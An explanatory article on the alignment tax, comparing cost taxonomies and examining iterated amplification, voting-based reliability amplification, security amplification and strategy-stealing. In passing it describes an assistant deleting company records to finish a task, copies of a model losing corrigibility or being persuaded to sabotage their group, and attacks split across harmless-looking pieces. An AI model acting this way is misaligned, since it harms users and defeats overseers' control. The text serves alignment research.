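# The trade-off between robustness and competitiveness in AI alignment methods

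## What robustness and competitiveness mean for an alignment method

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. Alignment methods take computation and staff time, delay development, and sometimes make the finished system less capable. For many methods, these burdens grow with the reliability required. A developer that accepts them may therefore fall behind one that does not, and since at least 2017 researchers have argued about how large the burdens are and who could bear them.

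Two AI projects might start with the same chips, staff and half-trained model, and both continue the training on answers that the model writes. The first project uses every answer, while the second has another model check each answer three times and discards any that fails a check. Each check takes about as much computation as writing the answer, so the second project uses about four times as much computation per answer. If writing answers takes up a third of the first project's computation, the second needs about twice as much computation in total to process the same number of answers (2/3 + 4 × 1/3 = 2).

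How much the second project gains from its three checks depends on whether they fail independently. If each check misses one bad answer in ten and the failures are independent, only one bad answer in a thousand gets past all three. But the failures are probably not independent when one model does all the checking. If that model can't recognize a certain kind of error, it will pass the same bad answer three times, and the second and third checks will add nothing. The loss is more obvious, because with the same resources as its rival, the second project must train on fewer answers and accept a weaker model, find money for more chips, or finish later.

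*Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023), a paper for institutions that fund alignment work, defines alignment as the extent to which an AI system acts in the way its developer intended. The alignment tax is the extra money, developer time and computation that an aligned system requires compared with an unaligned alternative, plus any performance it loses. The word "tax" can mislead because it covers more than money, according to the reference entry on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate took place. At one extreme described in the entry, there is no tax, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system. At the other, aligning a system destroys all its usefulness, so the choice is between an unaligned system and none.

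Competitiveness is how close a system built with an alignment method comes to rival systems in performance, cost and date of arrival. Robustness is how rarely the method fails, including on unusual inputs and on inputs chosen to make it fail. Robustness here concerns the system's alignment, not its general competence. A commenter on *AI alignment landscape*, a post by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, pointed out that Christiano's diagram of the field applies the tax to alignment and not to competence. The commenter reasoned that a system with the right aims will make mistakes but will probably ask before doing something unusual and irreversible. People can't rely on this if unusual conditions can cause the system to lose those aims.

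### Average and worst-case behaviour

An assistant that handles ten million requests a day and answers one in a hundred clumsily gives 100,000 poor answers daily, and its users simply ask again. A second assistant might answer everything well, except that once in ten million requests it deletes a company's records because that is the quickest way to finish a task. The second assistant would score higher on a test of a thousand questions because its average behaviour is better, but its worst-case behaviour is much worse. If a clumsy answer costs its user ten cents, the first assistant does $10,000 of damage a day. A single deletion could easily exceed that, and asking again wouldn't restore the records.

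The average is also misleading because it weights each input by how often people usually send it. An attacker who has found the one input in ten million that breaks the system can send it repeatedly.

Rare failures are also hard to rule out. By a standard statistical rule, a developer who runs *n* tests without a failure can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that a failure happens less than once in ten million requests therefore takes about thirty million tests without a failure, and showing a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many. The result holds only if the tests resemble real use, and an attacker's inputs will not resemble the tests. Searching for failures directly can work better than random sampling, but it also takes computation.

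Older branches of engineering met this problem long ago. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) collected precedents such as space probes that nobody can repair after launch and the nearly bug-free code that NASA produced for some projects at a hundred times the usual cost per line. He wrote that most of the cost of a rocket goes into keeping it from exploding. Engineers who lack a deep understanding of a new system, he explained, don't know beforehand which part will fail, so they have to strengthen everything. This is an argument by analogy, and Yudkowsky drew his cases from fields where failure is ruinous and high costs are to be expected. The cases do show that making a system avoid a single catastrophe can be far more expensive than making it work well most days.

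A figure for the alignment tax means little unless it comes with the level of robustness achieved. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes*, an essay on early results from OpenAI and Anthropic, discusses language models that both companies had trained on human ratings of their answers. The training caused little loss on standard tests, and Anthropic's larger models showed some gain. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) builds on the possibility of such gains and disputes that "no tax" is the best case. But standard tests measure average behaviour. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* includes the sceptic's reply that this kind of training provides no safety worth mentioning, so its results can't show how much performance is lost by making a model safe. The essay also makes a weaker point that is easier to accept. A method that works 99% of the time still needs precautions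 for the other 1%, and if nothing goes wrong, that does not prove the precautions were unnecessary.

### Three classifications of the cost

The second project in the opening case could end up with a weaker model, spend more or finish later. Kokotajlo (2020) makes the same distinctions in *Three kinds of competitiveness*. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build or operate, and date-competitive if its developers can create it as soon as the rivals or not much later.

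Two months later, Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) divided competitiveness into two kinds. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system could do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead could train the system without "completely throwing away that lead". Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, instead described the burdens of alignment as "taxes". Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, online by January 2023, separates performance taxes (the aligned model does worse at something), development taxes (researchers, computation and payment for human feedback) and time-to-deployment taxes (the calendar time needed to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one).

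| What the costlier method affects | Kokotajlo | Hubinger | Leike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished system | Performance | Performance | Performance tax |
| Cost of running it | Cost | No clear place | Performance tax, if the extra computation makes up for lost quality |
| Cost of building it | Cost | Training | Development tax |
| Date of arrival | Date | Training | Time-to-deployment tax |

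Kokotajlo's and Leike's categories don't match exactly. If a method needed ten years of theoretical work and then ran in an afternoon, Kokotajlo would consider it far too late, because his measure covers the whole time until someone can build the system. Leike would record almost no delay, because he measures from the pretrained model onward, and he would count the ten years as a development cost.

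An advantage of Leike's scheme is that it separates a developer's one-time costs from burdens that recur with every answer. He guessed that the alignment work on InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, came to 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost. Most of that work would have been the same for a model ten times larger or smaller. If a model cost ten times as much to develop and the alignment work stayed the same, the share would fall to 0.5–2%, though Leike expected developers to spend more on aligning more expensive models. A performance tax does not shrink in this way, because it affects every user on every task it applies to.

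Only Hubinger's definition includes a lead, which is the time a rival would need to reach the leading project's present capability. A method that adds six months meets this definition for a project that is a year ahead, but not for one that is three months ahead. Training competitiveness therefore depends on the project's lead as well as the method. The definition is also lenient, since a project whose lead shrinks from a year to a week has not completely thrown it away. *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead* sets a considerably stricter standard, under which a safety-conscious group must be able to reach artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the range of human abilities) with more than a year of its lead left.

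### What computation can buy

Performance and cost are often two forms of the same loss. If an aligned model answers somewhat worse than its unaligned rival, its developer can let it write several answers to each question and keep the best. The lost quality comes back and the bill goes up. Leike uses this exchange to put the tax into one number: if the aligned model needs T% more computation in use to match the unaligned one, the tax is T%. A model that must always write two answers to keep up pays 100%, which is an overhead of 2x. A model that needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, and one on the rest, uses 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 units on average, a tax of 30%. (Leike gives 40% for this case, but he counts all four answers there and only the extra one in the case before.)

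A tax expressed as a percentage also needs a stated base. Leike considers AI systems that do alignment research for the next generation of models. If that research would cost 1% of the next model's development budget without any tax, a 1,000% tax raises it to 11%, which a developer might well accept. A 1,000% tax on the model's whole development cost would make the model eleven times as expensive.

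Extra computing can make up for only some losses in performance. Generating more answers helps only if at least one is good and there is a way to identify it. Other losses remain however much computing the system uses. Kokotajlo mentions proposals to train AI systems to avoid having large effects on the world. Such a system might be cheap and available early, but it would still be a poor adviser to a head of state, whose decisions have large effects.

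Calendar time is harder still to buy. Let *S* be the time that a method spends on steps which more computation cannot shorten, *P* the time it spends on computing at present, and *k* the factor by which the developer increases its computing power. If the computing divides perfectly among the new chips, the total time is

T = S + P/k.

If a project takes eight weeks of human work and four weeks of computing, ten times the computing power cuts the total from twelve weeks to 8.4, but no amount can cut it below eight. Leike's account of how OpenAI aligned its models around 2022 shows what goes into *S*. Staff collected prompts and example answers, trained the model on them, gathered human comparisons of its new answers, trained a second model to predict those comparisons, used the second model to train the first again, and had people evaluate the result. Each step could start only after the previous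 one finished, and most needed debugging. Yudkowsky had foreseen that if people must approve every major action of a system, their speed limits the speed of the project.

*S* can still change. OpenAI's sequence took about nine months for GPT-3 and later about three, because the team could reuse data and code. If AI systems take over the rating of answers, some human time becomes computing time, which developers can buy. Leike cautioned, however, that more capable models would at some point need different techniques, and a faster version of the old sequence does not help with those.

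How much a delay matters depends on the kind of competition. Kokotajlo offered two scenarios as illustrations, not forecasts. In one, an AI system improves itself so rapidly that the first project to reach a certain level takes control, so a system with twice the ability at half the price loses if it arrives 100 days late. In the other, the economy changes over decades, dates hardly matter, and the system with the best combination of performance and cost wins. These scenarios show that no single overhead figure is enough to determine whether a method is competitive.

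### Where the term comes from

In a February 2017 page, Yudkowsky stated the idea purely in terms of time. He compared a project that takes every shortcut with one that hurries where it can but stays careful enough to have more than a 25% chance of success. He claimed that, given the same ideand similar computing resources, the careful project would normally need at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. He offered this as a reasonable working premise, without measurements to support it.

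The phrase "alignment tax" came two years later. Wiktionary traces it to a 2019 talk in which Christiano credited the idea to Yudkowsky. Christiano described a tension between an AI that is "robustly trying to do what I want" and one that is competent, and he used the phrase to mean what he gives up by insisting on the first. This widened the idea from months of delay to any loss of ability.

Christiano also named two responses to the tax, which EA Forum's *Alignment tax* summarises. One is to pay it, by persuading individual developers to accept it or by helping groups of them coordinate to do so. The other is to reduce it, either by speeding up work on the kinds of algorithm that are already easier to align or by finding ways to align the kinds that developers use anyway. A developer that pays the tax alone needs a lead over its competitors, and developers that pay it together need some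 assurance that the others are paying it too. Reducing the tax would remove both requirements, provided that the method with the lower tax still works on rare inputs and under deliberate attack. If robustness raises the tax, it may limit which developers can use a robust method and for how long.

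## Why making iterated amplification more robust makes it slower

By 2019, when he used the phrase "alignment tax", Christiano had spent more than two years on iterated amplification, a method meant to keep that tax low. It trains a model to imitate many copies of its predecessor working together under human direction, then repeats the process. In early tests, the basic method used about twice as much computation as ordinary training. Making it robust means repeating work and cutting tasks into smaller pieces. Both require more computation, and cutting tasks into small pieces may also remove abilities that a rival system would keep.

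### Amplification and distillation

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a person choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. Nobody can judge such designs at a glance, and waiting to see how the city fares would take ten years. In the amplification step, the person asks one copy of the current model which design is more useful, another what each would cost, and another what could go wrong, then reads the answers and chooses. Together, the person and the copies give a better answer than one copy could, but they take longer.

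In the distillation step, the developer trains the model on the original question and the group's final answer, leaving out the intermediate work. The model learns to produce in a single call an answer that took the group many calls. In the next round, the person works with copies of this improved model, and the group's answers improve again.

The model knows nothing at first, so the person has to answer alone. Suppose the person consults two copies of the model in every later round, and each new model imitates its group perfectly. The model imitates one person after the first round, three after the second and seven after the third. After *n* rounds it imitates 2ⁿ − 1 people, according to a commenter on *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Ajeya Cotra's summary of the method. After ten rounds, it would imitate 1,023 people.

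The usual alternative is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and learns those that earn a high score. Any score for a transit plan would omit things people care about, and a model could find plans that score well only because of those omissions. Iterated amplification uses no such score; the model learns what counts as a good plan from how the person combines the answers. This is safe only if both steps preserve alignment in every round, which Cotra lists as an assumption that nobody had yet shown to hold.

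Christiano wanted the finished model to cost no more to run than a system trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. Cotra thought this was reasonable because the finished product is just another trained model, but she left open whether the training would be affordable. In Leike's terms, the method was supposed to have a development tax but no performance tax.

Christiano and colleagues measured how much training iterated amplification needed on five small problems. In one of them, the model saw a rule for rearranging 64 items and had to work out where an item would be after dozens of rearrangements. A question about 20 rearrangements splits into two questions about ten. Compared with a model trained directly on the correct answers, the model needed modestly more training steps and about twice the computation per question. Producing each answer took between three and ten calls to the model,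 and the team trained on each answer about ten times, so production and training used about the same amount of computation. Because another machine produced the answers in parallel, the extra computation added no calendar time.

The 2x overhead on these problems is weak evidence about the overhead on real work. A short program did the splitting in place of a person, and the team acknowledged that the experiments provided no evidence about whether people can split up real tasks. The team also added no protection against rare failures, though its measurements show why some may be necessary. The group was slightly less accurate on harder questions than the model had been on easier ones, because the group needed several correct answers to produce one.

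### Repeating work to remove chance failures

Ten copies of a model that each fail 1% of the time have a 9.6% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of at least one failure. If a single failure spoils the group's answer, and the next model learns to fail as often as the group did, ten copies of the next model will spoil 63% of their answers.

Ordinary mistakes don't have to build up this badly, because the person will often notice them. Christiano was more concerned about a copy that stops being corrigible, his word for being honest with people, following their instructions and helping them correct mistakes. Such a copy might do damage that the person doesn't notice.

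His remedy, which he proposed in 2016 under the name reliability amplification, is to have several copies do the same work and then combine their answers. With three copies and a majority vote, the result is wrong only if at least two copies fail. If each copy fails with probability *p* and the failures are independent, the chance of this is

3p²(1 − p) + p³,

or about 0.03% when *p* is 1%. Five copies bring it down to about 0.001%. If three copies work on each of the ten sub-answers, the chance of at least one failure falls from 9.6% to 0.3%, for three times the computation.

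Counting votes is harder when a question has more than one good answer. Two good transit plans may have nothing in common, so a vote on exact plans might never produce a majority. Christiano therefore suggested that three copies discuss the problem, propose one action each, and vote for every proposal they approve of. This helps only if good copies can recognize good proposals. If each copy picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad answer, and the copies can't tell which is which, the failure rate stays at 1% no matter how many copies take part.

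Discussion also leaves the copies less time to think about the problem, so the group becomes less capable as it becomes more reliable. Each round of ordinary amplification has to add more capability than discussion removes. Christiano thought it was plausible but far from certain that it would.

Voting requires much more computation when a task has many levels. Suppose a person splits a question, the copies split their parts in the same way, and so on for ten levels. If three copies produce every answer, and each asks for its own sub-answers, the work triples at every level. By the bottom level it has grown by a factor of 3¹⁰ = 59,049, which turns one second of computing into more than 16 hours. The copies could avoid this by sharing sub-answers, but only where they ask the same sub-questions.

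Distillation always avoids the multiplication. The developer runs the vote for one level, trains a model on the results, and uses that single model wherever the next level needs an answer. Producing the training answers takes three times as much computation in each round, and so three times as much over all ten rounds. In the 2018 experiments, producing answers took about half of the computation, so tripling that half would have raised the overhead from 2x to 4x.

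Current practice suggests that the distillation step is affordable. According to Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, a developer can reproduce what a model learned through reinforcement learning by training another model on its outputs, and this costs far less than the original learning. But a model that is a good copy on average may still be unreliable in rare cases. Suppose the voted answers are wrong 0.03% of the time and the new model fails to reproduce one answer in 200. The new model then fails about 0.5% of the time, which removes most of the benefit of voting. Three copies of the new model could vote on every user's request and cut the rate to about 0.0075%, if they fail independently. That would triple the running cost, which distillation was supposed to keep level with a rival's.

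Voting has worked on a very long task. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a language model solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model produced one move, and for each step the system kept calling the model until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. The system also threw away answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these were more likely to be wrong. It completed the puzzle without an error.

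According to the cost formulas from this work, splitting the puzzle into smaller pieces makes reliability cheaper. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, a 95% chance of completing 1,000 steps requires a margin of three votes at each step, and a million steps require a margin of only four. If each call had to cover 1,000 steps, the million-step task would cost about 17,000 times as much, because two attempts at such a long piece would rarely match exactly. The puzzle is a very favourable case, however. The prompt already contained the correct strategy, which a person comparing transit designs would not have. Each move also depended only on the previous move and the current position of the disks, so splitting the task lost no necessary information.

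### Failures that every copy shares

The results above depend on failures being independent. Meyerson and colleagues checked this by running their model twice on 10,000 sampled steps, and it got no step wrong both times. Even so, one step of the full puzzle took 18 rounds of voting.

Extra votes soon stop helping if some inputs make every copy fail. The table assumes each copy fails on 1% of inputs. In the last column, 0.1% of all inputs make every copy fail, and the remaining failures are independent.

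| Copies voting | Failure rate if all failures are independent | Failure rate if 0.1% of inputs defeat every copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.10% |
| 101 | Practically zero | 0.10% |

Moving from three copies to five takes two thirds more compute and adds almost no robustness. On some inputs, voting increases the failure rate. If each copy fails 60% of the time on an input, a majority vote of three fails 65% of the time.

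Shared failures are common in language models. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 50 answers by GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, to each of a set of graduate-level science questions. In 77% of cases at least four fifths of the answers agreed, and in 48% of those cases the majority was wrong. More voting would not correct these errors, though the rate is probably much lower on everyday work because the questions are unusually hard.

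Using different models helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote did not always select it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models are more likely to agree on their wrong answers.

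All of this evidence concerns wrong answers on tests. Lapses in corrigibility might be more random, in which case voting would work better. But an attacker would look for inputs that make every copy fail.

### Splitting tasks so that no copy sees the attack

Christiano discusses this problem in *Universality and security amplification*. If a clever argument can persuade one copy to sabotage the group, it can persuade all ten copies that see it. He proposed a separate measure against such attacks, security amplification, in which the group divides a task so finely that no copy sees enough of the input for the attack to work. One of his examples is a phrase that makes a model fail whenever it reads the phrase. Separate copies could each handle one word while others worked with a description of how the words fit together, so the group could interpret the sentence without any copy reading the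 whole phrase.

This can work only if sufficiently simple questions are safe. Christiano defined the complexity of a question *Q* as

k(Q) = −log µ(Q),

where µ(Q) is the probability that a random but well-meaning way of generating questions would produce *Q*. A question that turns up once in a billion tries is more complex than one that turns up once in a thousand. If every copy receives only questions simpler than the simplest successful attack, no attack reaches a copy.

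Splitting a question lowers complexity by removing context. For example, to find out whether an event helped cause the Great Depression, the group might ask when the event happened. Thousands of other questions lead to the same sub-question, so it is more common than the original question. If each question has 16 sub-questions, Christiano's calculation requires that nobody who sees one of them can guess the original with probability above 1/32. He expected someone to find a better definition of complexity, so these numbers are only a sketch.

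Christiano also considered how a developer could check that simple questions are safe for a careful person to answer. Someone who writes a test question every 30 seconds produces about 200,000 a year, and ten people produce two million. Testers who look for weaknesses might find attacks ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling, so their two million questions could be equivalent to 20 million to two billion random ones. Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions contain no attack and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰, but he didn't know where between those numbers attacks would begin to appear.

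Splitting a task into smaller pieces takes many more calls. One call can read a whole 1,000-word message, while a system that reads one word per call and joins the results two at a time needs 1,000 calls to read it and another 999 to join the results. Distillation can spread this work over several rounds, for example by splitting messages into sentences in one round and sentences into words in another.

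But distillation can't restore an ability the group loses when it splits the task. The computer engineer Wei Dai gave the example of translation. Someone who learned French by reading it for years may be unable to explain why one translation is right and another is wrong. They have to see the sentence, so the translation gets worse if no copy is allowed to see all of it. Christiano accepted this loss, and thought that after enough rounds the system might know no French and could only recommend a dictionary. He hoped it would still reason well enough to learn what it needed from outside sources.

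### Whether small pieces can compete

In 2018 Christiano's *Prize for probable problems* offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach would fail. Half of the money went to Dai, for his points about how hard it would be to learn corrigibility in small pieces. In the discussion of the prize, Dai argued that the method couldn't both be aligned and match the best systems. At best, it would be aligned if people broke tasks down far enough, or match the best systems if they didn't.

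Christiano answered that he was trying to compete only with particular learning algorithms. For each powerful technique, he wanted an aligned version that "works nearly as well". At the time he was working on reinforcement learning and on the combination of search and learning in the game-playing program AlphaZero. Copying human skills in large pieces was a different technique with its own dangers, and he did not claim to have a safe version of it.

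Dai objected that this was close to cheating, since a competitor would be free to use the larger pieces. He also couldn't see where the competition was supposed to end, since a sufficiently capable system trained by reinforcement learning might learn to do anything, including running some other kind of AI. Christiano replied that he needed a safe version of the search that the learning algorithm itself carries out. He considered whatever the trained system later decided to do a separate problem, which a trustworthy human in its place would also face.

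Christiano's answer narrows the research problem to a tractable one, but it doesn't help a developer whose rivals ignore the restriction. A customer who needs a translation won't care which learning algorithm produced it. The objection has become more important because current language models learn from whole texts, so learning from large pieces is now standard.

Dai also doubted that small pieces could keep up with reinforcement learning, where success often depends on searching a huge number of possibilities. William Saunders suggested that they might keep up by learning which possibilities to skip. For example, a system might look for a string of *d* zeros and ones that meets some condition. Checking every string takes up to 2ᵈ steps. The group first searches short strings in full, and the developer distills the results into a model that learns which branches to skip. The group then uses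 this model to search longer strings, and the process repeats. If skipping reduces the choices at each position from 2 to an average of 1.4, a search of length 20 falls from about a million paths to about 840. Christiano pointed out that AlphaZero improves in the same way.

Dai replied that the group may have no access to what the model has learned. Suppose the model finds strings of length *d* quickly because it has learned a pattern in the first digit. The group now needs a string of length *d* + 1. It has one copy search the strings that begin with 0 and another search those that begin with 1. Both searches fix the first digit, so the pattern no longer saves time, and each search takes 2ᵈ steps. The copies can't describe the pattern to the group because they have no access to how they find the strings. If this happens at every length, the number of steps doubles with every digit.

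Saunders proposed that the group also ask, before each search, how likely a given beginning is to lead to a solution. The model can learn to answer this, so the group can try the most promising branch first. That reduces the average search time, but not the worst case. Dai pointed out that useful knowledge may not take the form of such an estimate. Saunders thought the group needed only some of the shortcuts to keep improving, but he conceded that for a time an unaligned system might solve problems that an aligned one could not.

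AlphaZero is evidence for Saunders's view in cases where an estimate of each position is enough to guide the search. Dai's objection is still strong for skills that nobody can put into words, and the exchange gives no way to tell in advance how much of an expert's ability consists of such skills.

### Attacks that only the whole reveals

Even a developer who gives up those skills might not get full security. Eric Langlois won $3,000 of the prize money for arguing that an attack can corrupt the whole system without corrupting any copy. Simple parts that follow simple rules can together carry out any computation, as the parts of a computer do. An attacker could therefore write an input that the group runs like a program, while each copy does a small, harmless task.

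Saunders added that smaller pieces may make some attacks harder to detect. Suppose a letter requests a payment in one paragraph and changes the account number in another. Someone who reads the entire letter might become suspicious, while two people who read one paragraph each would notice nothing. Adding a copy that reads everything might catch the attack, but it would bring back the danger that splitting was supposed to remove.

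The group can also go wrong without an attacker. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano describes a group that asks one copy what the user wants and then asks another which behaviour would best achieve it. Each question is harmless on its own, but together they produce a system that pursues a fixed description of the user's wishes, even if the description is wrong and the user objects. Christiano thought that the person directing the group would have to understand how such problems arise, and that this understanding needed more theoretical work.

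Yudkowsky made a broader criticism in a summary published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He could not find a setting of the method's many variables that made the whole scheme work, because Christiano's answers to some objections seemed to make other difficulties worse. Piece size illustrates this problem, since smaller pieces make the copies harder to attack but preserve less skill and context.

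### Experiments with people, and what followed

Experiments can show whether people can split up difficult work at all. The non-profit Ought studied this question under the name factored cognition. Ought (2018) described the aim as answering difficult questions by dividing the thinking among workers who don't know the big picture. The workers were people, though Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) set out a plan to automate their work step by step.

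By October 2019, more than 60 participants were together working over 150 hours a week, according to the EA Forum summary *Progress update October 2019*. Ought had by then stopped asking them to break down whole tasks and instead had them break down the evaluation of experts' work. The judges could read only 650 characters. Ought was also testing whether language models could do the decomposition, and reached 30% accuracy on a set of complex questions. Language models have improved greatly since then, so this figure is out of date.

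Ought (2020) reported an experiment on short, structured arguments about film reviews. Participants did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones when they saw no layers of supporting argument, but did better than chance when they evaluated one or two layers a step at a time. Ought called its analysis exploratory and acknowledged weaknesses in the method. The result shows that divided evaluation can detect some bad arguments, but beating chance is a low standard for a method that has to compete with someone who reads the whole review.

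Some problems are easier to divide. In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, people worked on mathematics problems in short shifts and passed on their notes. One discussion of the results mentions a problem about prime numbers that needed a fast primality test, which someone could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. The organizers saw the experiment as a small piece of evidence on a much larger question. None of these studies measured rare failures or attacks, so they don't show how much robustness slows amplification.

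Christiano later added a note to his work on security amplification, saying the general approach still seemed plausible to him but the splitting procedure he had proposed could not work on its own. Some developers adopted the basic loop to make models more capable. In 2025, Deep Cogito's *Cogito v1 Preview* presented a family of language models that the company says it trained by iterated distillation and amplification. The company's published results come from standard benchmarks, so they don't measure robustness.

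Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which is working on a different way to deal with rare failures. ARC wants to analyse the algorithms inside a model to estimate how often it would cause a catastrophe, and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. If this works, a developer would no longer need to sample millions of answers to find a failure that almost never happens. The plan depends on methods that ARC is still trying to develop. One of ARC's stated goals is a "manageable alignment tax".

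## The view that safe methods must be nearly as cheap as unsafe ones

Christiano's goal was an aligned version of each powerful technique that is nearly as good as the original. This goal can also serve as a general rule for choosing what to research, under which a method is worth pursuing only if a developer could adopt it without falling noticeably behind. The rule is demanding because Christiano did not want to sacrifice reliability for competitiveness. In *Prize for probable problems*, he hoped for a method that people could know would work even under extremely pessimistic assumptions.

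### The case for the requirement

A slow method is no use if no careful developer has a long enough lead to use it without falling behind. An agreement among all developers would solve this, but alignment researchers can't count on one, and they can't know years ahead which developer will be in front. A method that puts its user at almost no competitive disadvantage would work for any developer, whether ahead or behind. Christiano has called competitive pressure, in some sense, the only reason there is a problem. Without it, people could wait until they understood what they were building.

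His choice of techniques followed from this. He worked on reinforcement learning and AlphaZero-style search because he thought they were the most likely forms of powerful AI in the short term. He also thought they were especially hard to align, so solutions for them would probably work for other kinds of AI. His guess was partly right. Developers train today's language models with reinforcement learning, but only after training them to imitate a huge amount of human text.

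The requirement is easier to meet than it may sound, because Christiano defines alignment modestly. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, he said an aligned system is one that is trying to do what its user wants. Such a system only has to be about as competent as the unaligned system it competes with.

### Copying the strategies of unaligned systems

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano explained why aligned AI would only need to keep up with unaligned AI. In his example, unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. The assumption is that for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has a corresponding strategy that gains them about as much influence. If the AI makes money by trading, an aligned AI can trade in the same way and pay the profits into its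 owner's account. People can therefore gather resources now and decide later what kind of future they want.

Christiano credits the underlying argument to Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher. Suppose people split into 99 groups, and each group matches the unaligned AI in resources and skill. The contest is then symmetrical, so all 100 parties can expect equal shares of influence, and people keep 99% of the total.

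The symmetry fails if the groups' AI systems are worse, which Christiano considered the most important weakness of the assumption. If every smart AI inevitably wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, building one would be an excellent strategy for someone who wants paperclips but useless to everyone else. An alignment method that makes AI systems less competitive causes a milder version of the same problem, because people who use it can copy the strategy but can't carry it out as well.

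Some strategies can't be copied even if alignment requires no sacrifice. An AI that doesn't need living people can threaten to release a plague, and a minority can threaten to destroy the world unless it receives half of everything. Christiano concluded that the assumption isn't strictly true but is close enough to use for planning. He added that a majority could often stop a minority instead of imitating it. One critic pointed out that a hidden AI might strike before anyone knew they had an opponent.

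Dai saw a deeper conflict between competing well and staying corrigible, because a corrigible AI defers to its user even when the user is mistaken, and a rival can exploit those mistakes. Christiano replied that he was imagining an AI that makes the user money and keeps the user in control of it, not one that starts a car company because the user has heard that car companies are profitable. Dai suspected that the user's "short-term preferences" became narrow whenever Christiano argued for safety and broad whenever he argued for competitiveness. Christiano answered that the narrow versions were only candidates for a training step, and that the finished AI would learn from a smarter system that knew everything an unaligned AI knew about useful resources. Strategy-stealing therefore depends on amplification, because the finished AI can keep up only if the group that trains it keeps up.

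Dai also suggested treating strategy-stealing as a research goal, since nobody could yet assume it would work. If it proved too hard, he thought it would make more sense to seek a decisive advantage over unaligned projects or to have governments coordinate against them.

### How small the tax must be

Buck Shlegeris, who had worked with Christiano on the 2018 amplification experiments, doubted that known alignment methods could match a system trained purely for capability, even if developers carried them out perfectly. A commenter on a short post in which he raised such doubts asked what he meant by "competitive". The commenter measured the alignment tax on a scale from 0% (no tax) to 100% (no safe system is possible), and thought 0% was too much to hope for, partly because an AI that waits for people to check its work is slower than one that doesn't. The commenter asked whether a tax of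 1% would already count as failure, or whether the worry was that safe methods would reach a limit beyond which the tax would climb to 100%.

On this scale, a system that gets half as much done with the same resources pays 50%, which corresponds to an overhead of 2x. An overhead of 10x corresponds to 90%. The strategy-stealing example gives a way to test how much such losses matter. If aligned systems start with 99% of all resources and lose a fraction *t* of them once, their remaining share is

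0.99(1 − t) / [0.99(1 − t) + 0.01].

The loss is more serious if it slows growth. Suppose the unaligned systems' resources double in each period while the aligned systems' resources grow by a factor of only 2^(1 − t). The unaligned systems then catch up after log₂(99)/t, or about 6.6/t, periods.

| Tax | Aligned share after a one-time loss | Doublings until unaligned systems draw level |
|---|---|---|
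| 1% | 99.0% | 663 |
| 10% | 98.9% | 66 |
| 50% | 98.0% | 13 |
| 90% | 90.8% | 7 |

A majority this large can withstand a heavy one-time tax, and 663 doublings would probably exhaust any available resources long before the unaligned systems caught up. But the starting point is generous. If the two sides begin with equal resources, a 10% tax on growth leaves the aligned side with one third of the total after ten doublings. In a race to finish first, the gap between projects matters more than their shares of resources. A 1% tax delays a one-year project by less than four days, so it changes the outcome only if a rival is closer behind than that.

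The philosopher Joe Carlsmith described a stranger case in which 1% might matter in *Can goodness compete?*, a talk from July 2025. He imagined agents with "locust-like" values, who want only to consume resources and expand as fast as possible. They might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Anyone who wanted the galaxy for something else would refuse and fall behind, even with a perfectly aligned AI. One commenter thought defenders would probably have the advantage in space and estimated that ignoring the locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value. More efficient alignment methods can't remove this disadvantage, because it comes from what the AI's owner wants.

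A steady tax of 1%, then, is rarely decisive in the conflicts that alignment methods can affect. Shlegeris's own explanation of the gap fits the worry about a rising tax much better. He argued that many alignment proposals restrict an AI to reasoning that people can follow, and that some powerful strategies probably depend on concepts that people grasp slowly or not at all. Christiano gives the example of an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an inscrutable argument about physics. People can approve the design and see what happens, or reject it and permanently give up a large set of things the AI could do. If they can follow 99 of every 100 useful proposals from today's model, they lose 1% of those proposals by rejecting the rest. If they can follow only ten of every 100 from a later model, they lose 90%. A low tax on present systems is therefore weak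 evidence about the tax on much more capable ones.

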